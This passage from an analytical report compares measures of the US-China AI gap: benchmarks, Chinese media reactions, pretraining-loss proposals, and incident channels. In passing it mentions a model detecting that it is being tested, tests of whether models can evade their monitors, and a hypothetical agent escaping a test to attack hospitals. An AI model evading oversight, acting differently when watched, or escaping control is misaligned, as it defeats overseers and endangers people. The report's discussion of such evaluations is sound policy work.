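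Most of these remedies do little to prevent withholding, which would take a penalty for not reporting. Leaving a country out of the table doesn't penalize one that wants to look weak. A compiler could publish its own estimate for every missing entry, as SIPRI does for arms transfers that governments don't report. Setting that estimate at the top of the plausible range would give a secretive government a reason to disclose, because withholding would make it look more threatening than it is. But it would also risk alarming rivals with inflated figures, as exaggerated US estimates of Soviet missiles did during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

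## Which Western measures Chinese institutions use, and which they reject

Even undistorted figures are of little use as a shared indicator if one side rejects them. Chinese newspapers, universities and companies already rely heavily on Western measures of AI. They object mainly to American government reports tied to sanctions or bans, and to private tests based on American jobs and laws. State media tend to lead with results favorable to China, but Chinese researchers and business journalists often also report unfavorable ones.

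### The China Daily article

On 9 October 2026, the state newspaper China Daily opened an article with Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap had shrunk to 3%. Most of the article's other evidence also came from Western sources. It reported that Artificial Analysis placed models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot close to the frontier, and it cited Stanford's AI Index and OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Over 30 days, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with about 55 trillion.

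The OpenRouter figures measure popularity, so they are weak evidence about a gap in performance. A cheap model attracts more use than an expensive one of equal quality, and a company that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI does not appear in the data.

The newspaper also quoted two Chinese experts. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, said China had been two to three years behind the United States before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind. The current gap he gives is at the low end of published estimates. Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better at Chinese-language tasks.

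Chinese-language coverage of the Bloomberg estimate included caveats. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) noted that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. 观察者网 relayed the Bloomberg analyst's warnings that such rankings change and that China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030.

### Chinese readings of Stanford's AI Index

Chinese news outlets drew different stories from the figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Xinhua's headline was *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026). The business magazine Caixin, in *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), led with the gap between the two countries' models, and its summary also listed American leads in investment and data centres.

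Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) is a much longer summary and covers figures that favour each country:

| Figure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | About $12 billion |
| Data centres | 5,427 | Fewer than 543 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of the world's new industrial robots | – | 54.4% |

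The Chinese figures for investment and data centres are calculated from the ratios that Fudan reports. The UN panel's later report, which also used Stanford's data, has higher counts of notable models, at 59 and 35.

Fudan researchers accept the investment figures but argue that they leave out public money, because Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023. This is a fair correction, but spread evenly over 24 years, that money comes to about $8 billion a year. American private investment would still be about 14 times as large as China's private total and this government money combined. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, since much of the government money is likely to have come in later years.

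They also repeat a result unfavorable to DeepSeek. On a test of whether models can keep facts straight when a user states a false belief, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from over 90% to 14.4%, while GPT-4o's fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. They do not object to Stanford as the source, although they note that experts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sit on the report's steering committee.

Some Chinese writers use unfavourable figures to praise China's progress. *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026), by the reporter who later wrote the October article, stressed that China was catching up despite a 23-fold American advantage in investment. Chinese accounts of compute often do the same, since a model looks more impressive when the company that built it has fewer chips.

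This argument sometimes relies on doubtful numbers. *华盛顿徒劳地望着DeepSeek尾灯开罚单* (2026), a commentary from the state-run Global Times (环球时报), contrasts a training cost of about $6 million for R1 with spending of more than $100 million at OpenAI. The $6 million is close to DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, and that estimate left out earlier research and experiments.

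### Replies to American government reports

Chinese officials do not appear to have answered CAISI's test results directly, but they have responded to the accusations and restrictions surrounding the tests. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 27 July the ministry called the American threats a typical form of "AI hegemony". The ministry responded again in September, after three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

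Moonshot partly agreed with the American testers when it announced Kimi K3, conceding "a noticeable gap in user experience" with the best American models, MarketWatch reported.

The 环球时报 commentary responded to an order that the US Department of Homeland Security published on 19 October 2026, telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. It dismissed the department's reasons as a list of things that "may" happen, with no proven case. It also described Code Arena, a Western coding leaderboard, as globally authoritative, because a new DeepSeek model had just come top of its list of open models. Trusting the leaderboard while doubting the security warning is consistent, since they concern different things, but a high coding rank is no evidence that a product is safe for government use.

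### Four objections

Chinese critics object that some Western assessments are politically motivated, and American officials have given them evidence to cite. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. The journal 文化纵横 (2026) published a translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put China three to 12 months behind. The journal warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact and served those who wanted to suppress China, but its headline, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground.

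A political motive is a good reason to check a result, but it does not make the result wrong. Chinese institutes can check much of CAISI's work on Chinese models themselves, because the models' weights and many of the tests are public.

The 环球时报 commentary argues that DeepSeek lets users everywhere inspect its models, while American companies sell black boxes. This is a fair point about the models, but the comparison itself is also partly secret. The South China Morning Post noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) that the British and American institutes had not named the American models behind the 76.2% average. Without the names, outsiders can't reproduce that half of the comparison.

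**Chinese language, law and industry.** *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), an article by the technology outlet 新智元 published on 网易, makes the most detailed case that American tests misjudge Chinese AI. It mainly criticizes the Vals Index, which combines tests in four fields and weights each field by its share of American GDP: 52.3% for finance, 36.6% for coding, 7.8% for law and 3.3% for tax.

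Translating the questions would not solve the problem. In one finance task, a model must work out from an American health insurer's filings whether the insurer owes its customers refunds. In Chinese, the task would still be about American insurance rules. A Chinese insurer deciding how many shares to buy has to apply different regulations to different documents.

The index also has no separate category for manufacturing, which the article puts at 26.6% of China's GDP and 10.5% of America's. This could affect which country's model ranks first. For example, if a hypothetical American model scored 50 on manufacturing and 70 on everything else, while a Chinese model scored 65 and 66, the American model would lead by 67.9 to 65.9 when manufacturing is weighted by its share of American GDP, but trail by 64.7 to 65.7 when it is weighted by its share of Chinese GDP.

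| Weights | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Chinese economy | 64.7 | 65.7 |

The models are the same in both rows, but the leader changes with the weights. Each set of weights fits a different economy, so neither is wrong. An indicator meant for both governments could consist of separate scores for each field, which readers could weight themselves.

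新智元's own example doesn't show that American tests underrate Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.66% to 60.88% on the Vals Index, but Kimi won by 49.93 to 44.58 on a new Chinese index, the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII). The Vals result was almost a tie, and both models are Chinese. The article also promotes CKII, whose founding company runs an expert community that designs tasks and evaluates models.

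Global Times' *Western vilification won’t slow growth of China’s AI* (2026) argues that a technology should be judged by how much value it creates and for how many people. 快科技's *DeepSeek 斩杀线 性能与价格新平衡* (2026) supports this argument with reports that foreign start-ups cut their monthly costs of running AI by 60–85% after switching to DeepSeek. The figures come from founders who chose to post about their savings, so they probably overstate a typical company's savings.

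Price matters a great deal to a country choosing which AI to adopt, but less to a government worried that a rival's best model could find a new way to hack into its power grid. CAISI also compares costs, and its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a similar American model supports the Chinese argument.

### Does acceptance follow flattering results?

State media's headlines fit this hypothesis fairly well. Xinhua used Nature's praise for an earlier Moonshot model as its headline in *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment'* (2025). In July 2026, China Daily ran *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) within days of that model's release.

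Several Chinese outlets have also reported unfavorable results, so selective reporting does not amount to rejecting them. The Hong Kong-based South China Morning Post reported K3's poor cyber result the day after the institutes published it. Its owner, Alibaba, competes with Moonshot, which may have made the story easier to run. The magazine 南风窗 (2026), in *“哎呀，一般一般，全球第三”*, also quoted Moonshot's concession, but joked about it in a headline that roughly means "oh, nothing special, just third in the world".

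Chinese media cite even CAISI's figures when they suit the story. 天下事's *美媒：中国刚刚抹去了美国在AI领域的领先地位* (2026), a Chinese account of the Axios article on K3, repeated without objection CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind. The estimate made K3's apparent leap look larger.

The best test of whether Chinese readers accept unfavorable measures would be their response to an unflattering result from a source that Chinese media had already praised. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index and Chinese models fell. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), a Vietnamese report, took the new results to mean that Chinese open-weight models still lagged behind American ones. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 called the revision reasonable and used it to explain why American models had pulled ahead. This response counts against the idea that Chinese readers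 accept only good news, though it comes from just one commentator.

Chinese institutions' reactions to a measure seem to depend on its publisher as well as its result. They readily cite American universities and companies, and are most hostile to government reports that accompany restrictions. The two influences are hard to separate, because the government reports are usually also the unflattering ones.

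Americans are selective too, although they don't always choose flattering results. Lutnick used CAISI's tests to claim dominance, while Axios announced that the American lead was gone based on Arena's rankings. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz describes this as a pattern. He says commentators declare the lead over when a Chinese model does well on one benchmark, and that this reasoning has repeatedly persuaded people in Washington.

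People can cite a wide gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that American policy is working, or a narrow one to demand tighter controls. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models just as the American lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

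### Chinese indices and test platforms

China has its own measures, and those that rank countries usually put the United States first and China second, as Western rankings do. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, part of the science ministry, ranks them this way in its Global AI Innovation Index. The index combines indicators such as infrastructure, research, industry and international cooperation, so it measures a country's whole AI sector rather than its best model.

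In July 2026 the Fudan-linked Center for Global AI Innovative Governance also ranked the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Its index covers governance, so it is even weaker evidence of what models can do. Still, both results show that Chinese institutions can publish rankings that put the United States first.

Other Chinese bodies run their own tests of the models. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs a benchmark system called Fangsheng. It varies the questions it draws from a large bank, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

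FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), gives some support to the objection about language. In December 2024, its human-judged test of Chinese-language ability ranked models from ByteDance and Baidu ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models from OpenAI and Google took the top two places on its automatically scored tests. SuperCLUE, a private Chinese-language benchmark, ranked an OpenAI model first in March 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 was the highest-ranked Chinese model. Testing in Chinese can narrow or reverse the gap, but doesn't always. These results are too old to show where the two countries stand now.

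Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a risk monitoring platform in November 2025. It covers Chinese, American and European models and four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each danger, it compares what a model can do with how well its safeguards work. This is closer to what CAISI and UK AISI measure than to a league table, so it is a promising basis for comparing methods.

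Chinese state media also use cruder measures. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes K3 as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Parameter count is easy to verify once the weights are public, but it is a poor guide to capability.

### Sanctions and rival forums

Some of the Chinese organisations best placed to help are under American sanctions. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025. American suppliers need a licence to send export-controlled technology to listed organisations. The listings make a joint test legally complicated and politically awkward, though they don't stop anyone from reading FlagEval's published scores. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the Chinese government can see CAISI and the sanctioning authority as one body.

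China prefers to work through the UN, where it backed the new scientific panel that the United States voted against. It has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, and China announced its establishment a year later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, along with 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

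Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University explains the thinking behind this in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She argues that countries should judge AI not only by benchmark rankings but also by whether it narrows the global development gap and strengthens international security. The new organisation's training programme fits these aims, but comparing frontier models would be a different job. Washington would also have much the same reason to distrust a Beijing-founded body as Beijing has to distrust CAISI.

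Xiao does want the two countries to discuss safety standards and risk evaluation. Fudan University's summary of the Stanford report goes further, calling frontier model assessment a shared technical problem and one of the few areas where China, the United States and Europe could reach substantial agreement. It suggests joint audits and continuous adversarial testing, and argues that such practical work has a better chance than long debates over grand concepts.

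## Proposals for a shared set of indicators

Most proposals that come close to a shared indicator had some other purpose. Two early ones were meant to help governments, or the world, keep track of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed ones in late 2026 to help companies slow down together. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents.

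### Government monitoring and a global observatory

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argue that AI develops too fast for ordinary policymaking to keep up. They want governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials can spot dangerous capabilities early.

CAISI and UK AISI now do part of this work, but a monitor that serves one government does not produce figures that a rival government will accept. CAISI and DeepSeek already disagree by about six months over the same model. If Beijing set up an equivalent of CAISI, the two bodies might publish conflicting official figures.

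In 2023, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory, an international body modelled partly on the IPCC. It would keep a standard database of AI incidents, a register of the most important AI systems, and common data on matters such as spending and where AI is used. It would also publish an annual report. Governments would remain responsible for regulation.

The observatory would be better suited to host a shared indicator than any national agency. However, its register would focus on the systems that affect the most people, and a widely used chatbot may be far less capable than a model that only a few hundred researchers can use. The UN's scientific panel now fills part of the same role, but it has no register or incident database.

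### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text and averages the results:

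loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 for that token, 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend line to the losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On that line, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. This means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

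Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss suits this purpose because it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, it saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

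He concedes that publishing the curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. It is rare for a leading developer to accept this disadvantage without a promise of anything in return. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later.

The loss curves for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can't be put on one chart. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this doesn't show which model is better.

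A model's average loss per token depends on how it divides words into tokens, even on the same text. Suppose two models both give the word "chocolate" a 25% probability. One treats it as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% probability, and has an average loss of 0.69. Their predictions are equally good, but the second model appears twice as good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, because both models then score 0.154.

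Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suspects that a change of this kind may affect the early part of OpenAI's own curve. He also notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A rival that watched only this number would have thought American AI had barely advanced for most of that time.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

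The main reason for that flat stretch is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan, replying to Pachocki in December, argued that this makes loss unsuitable as the sole basis for a limit. He compared it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which 机器之心 and Faisal report:

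| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but the last is 10.5 points ahead of the first. Epoch AI has measured progress of 14 points a year on its own index, and at that rate 10.5 points is nine months of progress. If the best American model were like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best Chinese one like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a table of losses would show a tie, although the American lead would be longer than the seven months that Epoch AI found on average between 2023 and 2025. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a false tie is especially dangerous because rivals who believe they are level take the greatest risks.

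Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. These figures are persuasive because the pattern appears in both companies' models and comparing models from one company avoids the problem of different test texts.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay within a limit. They could change the last phase of pretraining or add a second training objective, with little effect on the finished model. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so this would hardly affect sales. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a broad set of benchmarks only by making a worse product or lying.

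Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how loss can understate capability. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. They think auditors would catch something so crude but might struggle with subtler changes, where it is unclear what counts as cheating. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

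Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think a third party could write a common test text fairly easily, and that an imperfect standard could improve over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. Those methods could leak to a rival, or allow a sudden jump in capability if one company broke the agreement. A national indicator based on finished models would not show the build-up of unused methods.

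Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining could make models less safe, because companies might build smaller base models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning. Among four recent Claude models, those with larger base models behaved better in automated safety audits. Average misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

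### Anthropic's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI, and tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. He would also track how far AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research still involves people. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test models that outsiders can't access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators.

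His charts also show how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its released ones, which outsiders usually have to guess. Its best internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. That 6.9-point lead represents about two months of progress at the recent pace of Anthropic's internal models, which had gained 10.5 points since August, or six months at Epoch AI's slower yearly rate. Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind the best public American ones, so counting unreleased models could widen the gap greatly unless Chinese developers' internal models are just as far ahead of their public ones.

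The number should be interpreted with caution because Anthropic's version of the index gives higher scores than Epoch AI's. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version and 162.5 on Epoch AI's. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public one. A national figure compiled from company reports would contain many such differences, each tending to favour the reporting company.

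In September, Anthropic proposed that AI developers report three measures: how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. It published its own numbers and said it would expect them to change if developers agreed to slow down. The figure that drew the most attention was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

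The first of these measures may be a better guide to the future than any test score. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers believed help from AI explained much of Anthropic's faster progress. If they are right, a country whose AI does more of the research could pull ahead while its public models still appear equal to its rival's.

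It could also be the most alarming number to publish. A Chinese official who saw the share rise from 26% to 50% in a year might reasonably conclude that China had little time left to catch up.

### From companies to countries

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these measures for companies, and several things would have to change before governments could use them to compare countries.

Developers would first need common definitions. One company might say that AI leads a project when it chooses the experiments, and another when it writes most of the code. To compare loss, both countries' models would need to be tested on the same text, and a text only in English or only in Chinese would favour one side. This is easier to solve than the equivalent problem with benchmarks, because a tester needs only ordinary writing, with no questions or answer key. Each edition could use new articles and code in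 both languages.

Someone would then have to combine the companies' figures into a national one. If AI led 26% of research at one American company, 10% at a second and none at a third, the simple average would be 12%, but a rival worried about a breakthrough would care more about the 26%. A national figure for loss would be simpler, since it could be the loss of the country's best model.

Access is the hardest requirement. Evaluators must run the test text on a base model, before reinforcement learning, and companies rarely offer that version to the public. Outsiders can test it when the developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek did with V3. Measuring research and oversight requires people inside the company who can see its records. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's evaluators into companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek. The most likely alternative is for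 each country's evaluators to follow a common procedure at home, but each government would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

Finally, companies would have to take part. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented loss as a way for developers to keep the promises they made under the White House Accords to set safety standards. A voluntary standard among American developers could be a useful trial. It would become international only if Chinese developers joined, and they would probably want a say in the method first.

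### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), he described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers. Bessent also said he wanted the two countries to share a view of their common goals and threats. Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

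Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit later that week. They agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

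The summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make relations more durable. Such contact matters for a shared indicator because officials and technical staff would have to settle its units and definitions.

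None of this covers capability figures, and support in Washington for the transparency Bessent wants is limited. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that it would help China catch up, and he could object for the same reason to disclosing anything that Chinese developers might use.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues for "selective sharing", in which the two countries would exchange some information and withhold the rest. The incident channel is a modest example. A warning that an AI agent has escaped from a test and is attacking hospitals can help the other government protect itself without revealing how the developer built the agent. Scores for models already on sale would also be fairly safe to share. Training methods and results from unreleased models would be much harder to share.

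The security analyst James Lewis objects that the data needed for arms-control talks on AI is lacking. This is a serious problem for any agreement that sets limits, since New START's negotiators needed agreed units and counts before they could set limits. The objection is weaker against sharing figures, because a modest exchange is one way to start producing the data.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who compiles it | Who sees it |
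|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark (2021) | AI capabilities and effects on society | Each government | Mainly that government |
| Global AI Observatory (2023) | Incidents, major systems, spending and use | An international body | Everyone |
| Anthropic (September 2026) | AI's share of research, oversight of agents, division of compute | Each company, with outside evaluators | Everyone, though evaluators see more |
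| US–China channel (September 2026) | Serious incidents | The two governments | The two governments |
| Pachocki (November 2026) | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Each company, with no adjudicator named | Everyone |
| Kaplan (December 2026) | Capability scores, evasion tests, speed-up of research, loss | Each company, with outside evaluators | Evaluators, and the public in part |

### The main candidates compared

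No candidate meets all five conditions for a shared indicator.

| Candidate | Comparable? | Checkable? | Hard to game? | Safe to disclose? | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test scores | Mostly, but the choice of tests can favour one country | Yes for open-weight models, partly for closed ones | No, developers can train on the tasks | Yes, for released models | Probably, since both already cite them |
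| Jointly held secret tests | Yes, if both countries write the tasks | Only by the people who hold them | Mostly, until the tasks leak | Mostly, if only scores come out | Difficult, because both must trust the keeper |
| Compute totals | Only with an agreed unit | Partly, since rented and smuggled chips are hard to trace | Fairly, though owners can hide chips | Risky for China, because they show where export controls work | Unlikely in Beijing |
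| Data-centre capacity | Roughly, because chips differ in efficiency | Yes for large sites, by satellite | Fairly, though a building may be half empty | Yes, rivals can already see the sites | Probably, since neither has to hand anything over |
| Pretraining loss | Not yet, because companies use different texts and units | Only with access to the base model | No, a developer can cheaply make it look worse | Partly, but it shows rivals where a company stands | Unknown |
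| AI's share of AI research | No, companies can define "leads" differently | Only from inside the company | No, companies report it themselves | Risky, because it hints at future speed | Unlikely |
| Incident counts | No, better detection raises the count | Only when a victim or outsider notices | No, a country can fail to report | Yes for totals, less so for details | Possibly, building on the new channel |

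Incident counts would be a misleading way to compare countries, although they look like the natural next step after the September agreement. If one country had 10 serious incidents in a year and detected 8, while another had 20 and detected 4, the second would appear twice as safe despite having twice as many incidents. Publishing a ranking would also discourage both governments from using the channel, so the reports are more useful as warnings than as statistics.

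Compute totals depend less on what companies choose to report. This matters more now that, as Stanford HAI notes, leading developers have stopped disclosing their models' parameter counts. However, a national total is only loosely related to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half.

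Jointly held tests would take the most work but could settle the most questions. Each government could write half of the tasks and keep its half secret until testing day. Staff from both countries would then test closed models at the developer's offices and open-weight models on neutral machines. Afterwards they would publish the scores and retire the tasks.

A shared indicator made up half of American tasks and half of Chinese tasks should report the two halves separately. If an American model scored 70 on the American tasks and 62 on the Chinese ones, while a Chinese model scored 60 and 64, the American model would lead by four points on average. Separate scores would show that it led by ten points on the American tasks and trailed by two on the Chinese ones, so readers could see how much the result depended on who wrote the questions.

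Unlike a joint test, public test scores and data-centre estimates do not require a political agreement. An institute could publish them side by side now, using released models and satellite images.
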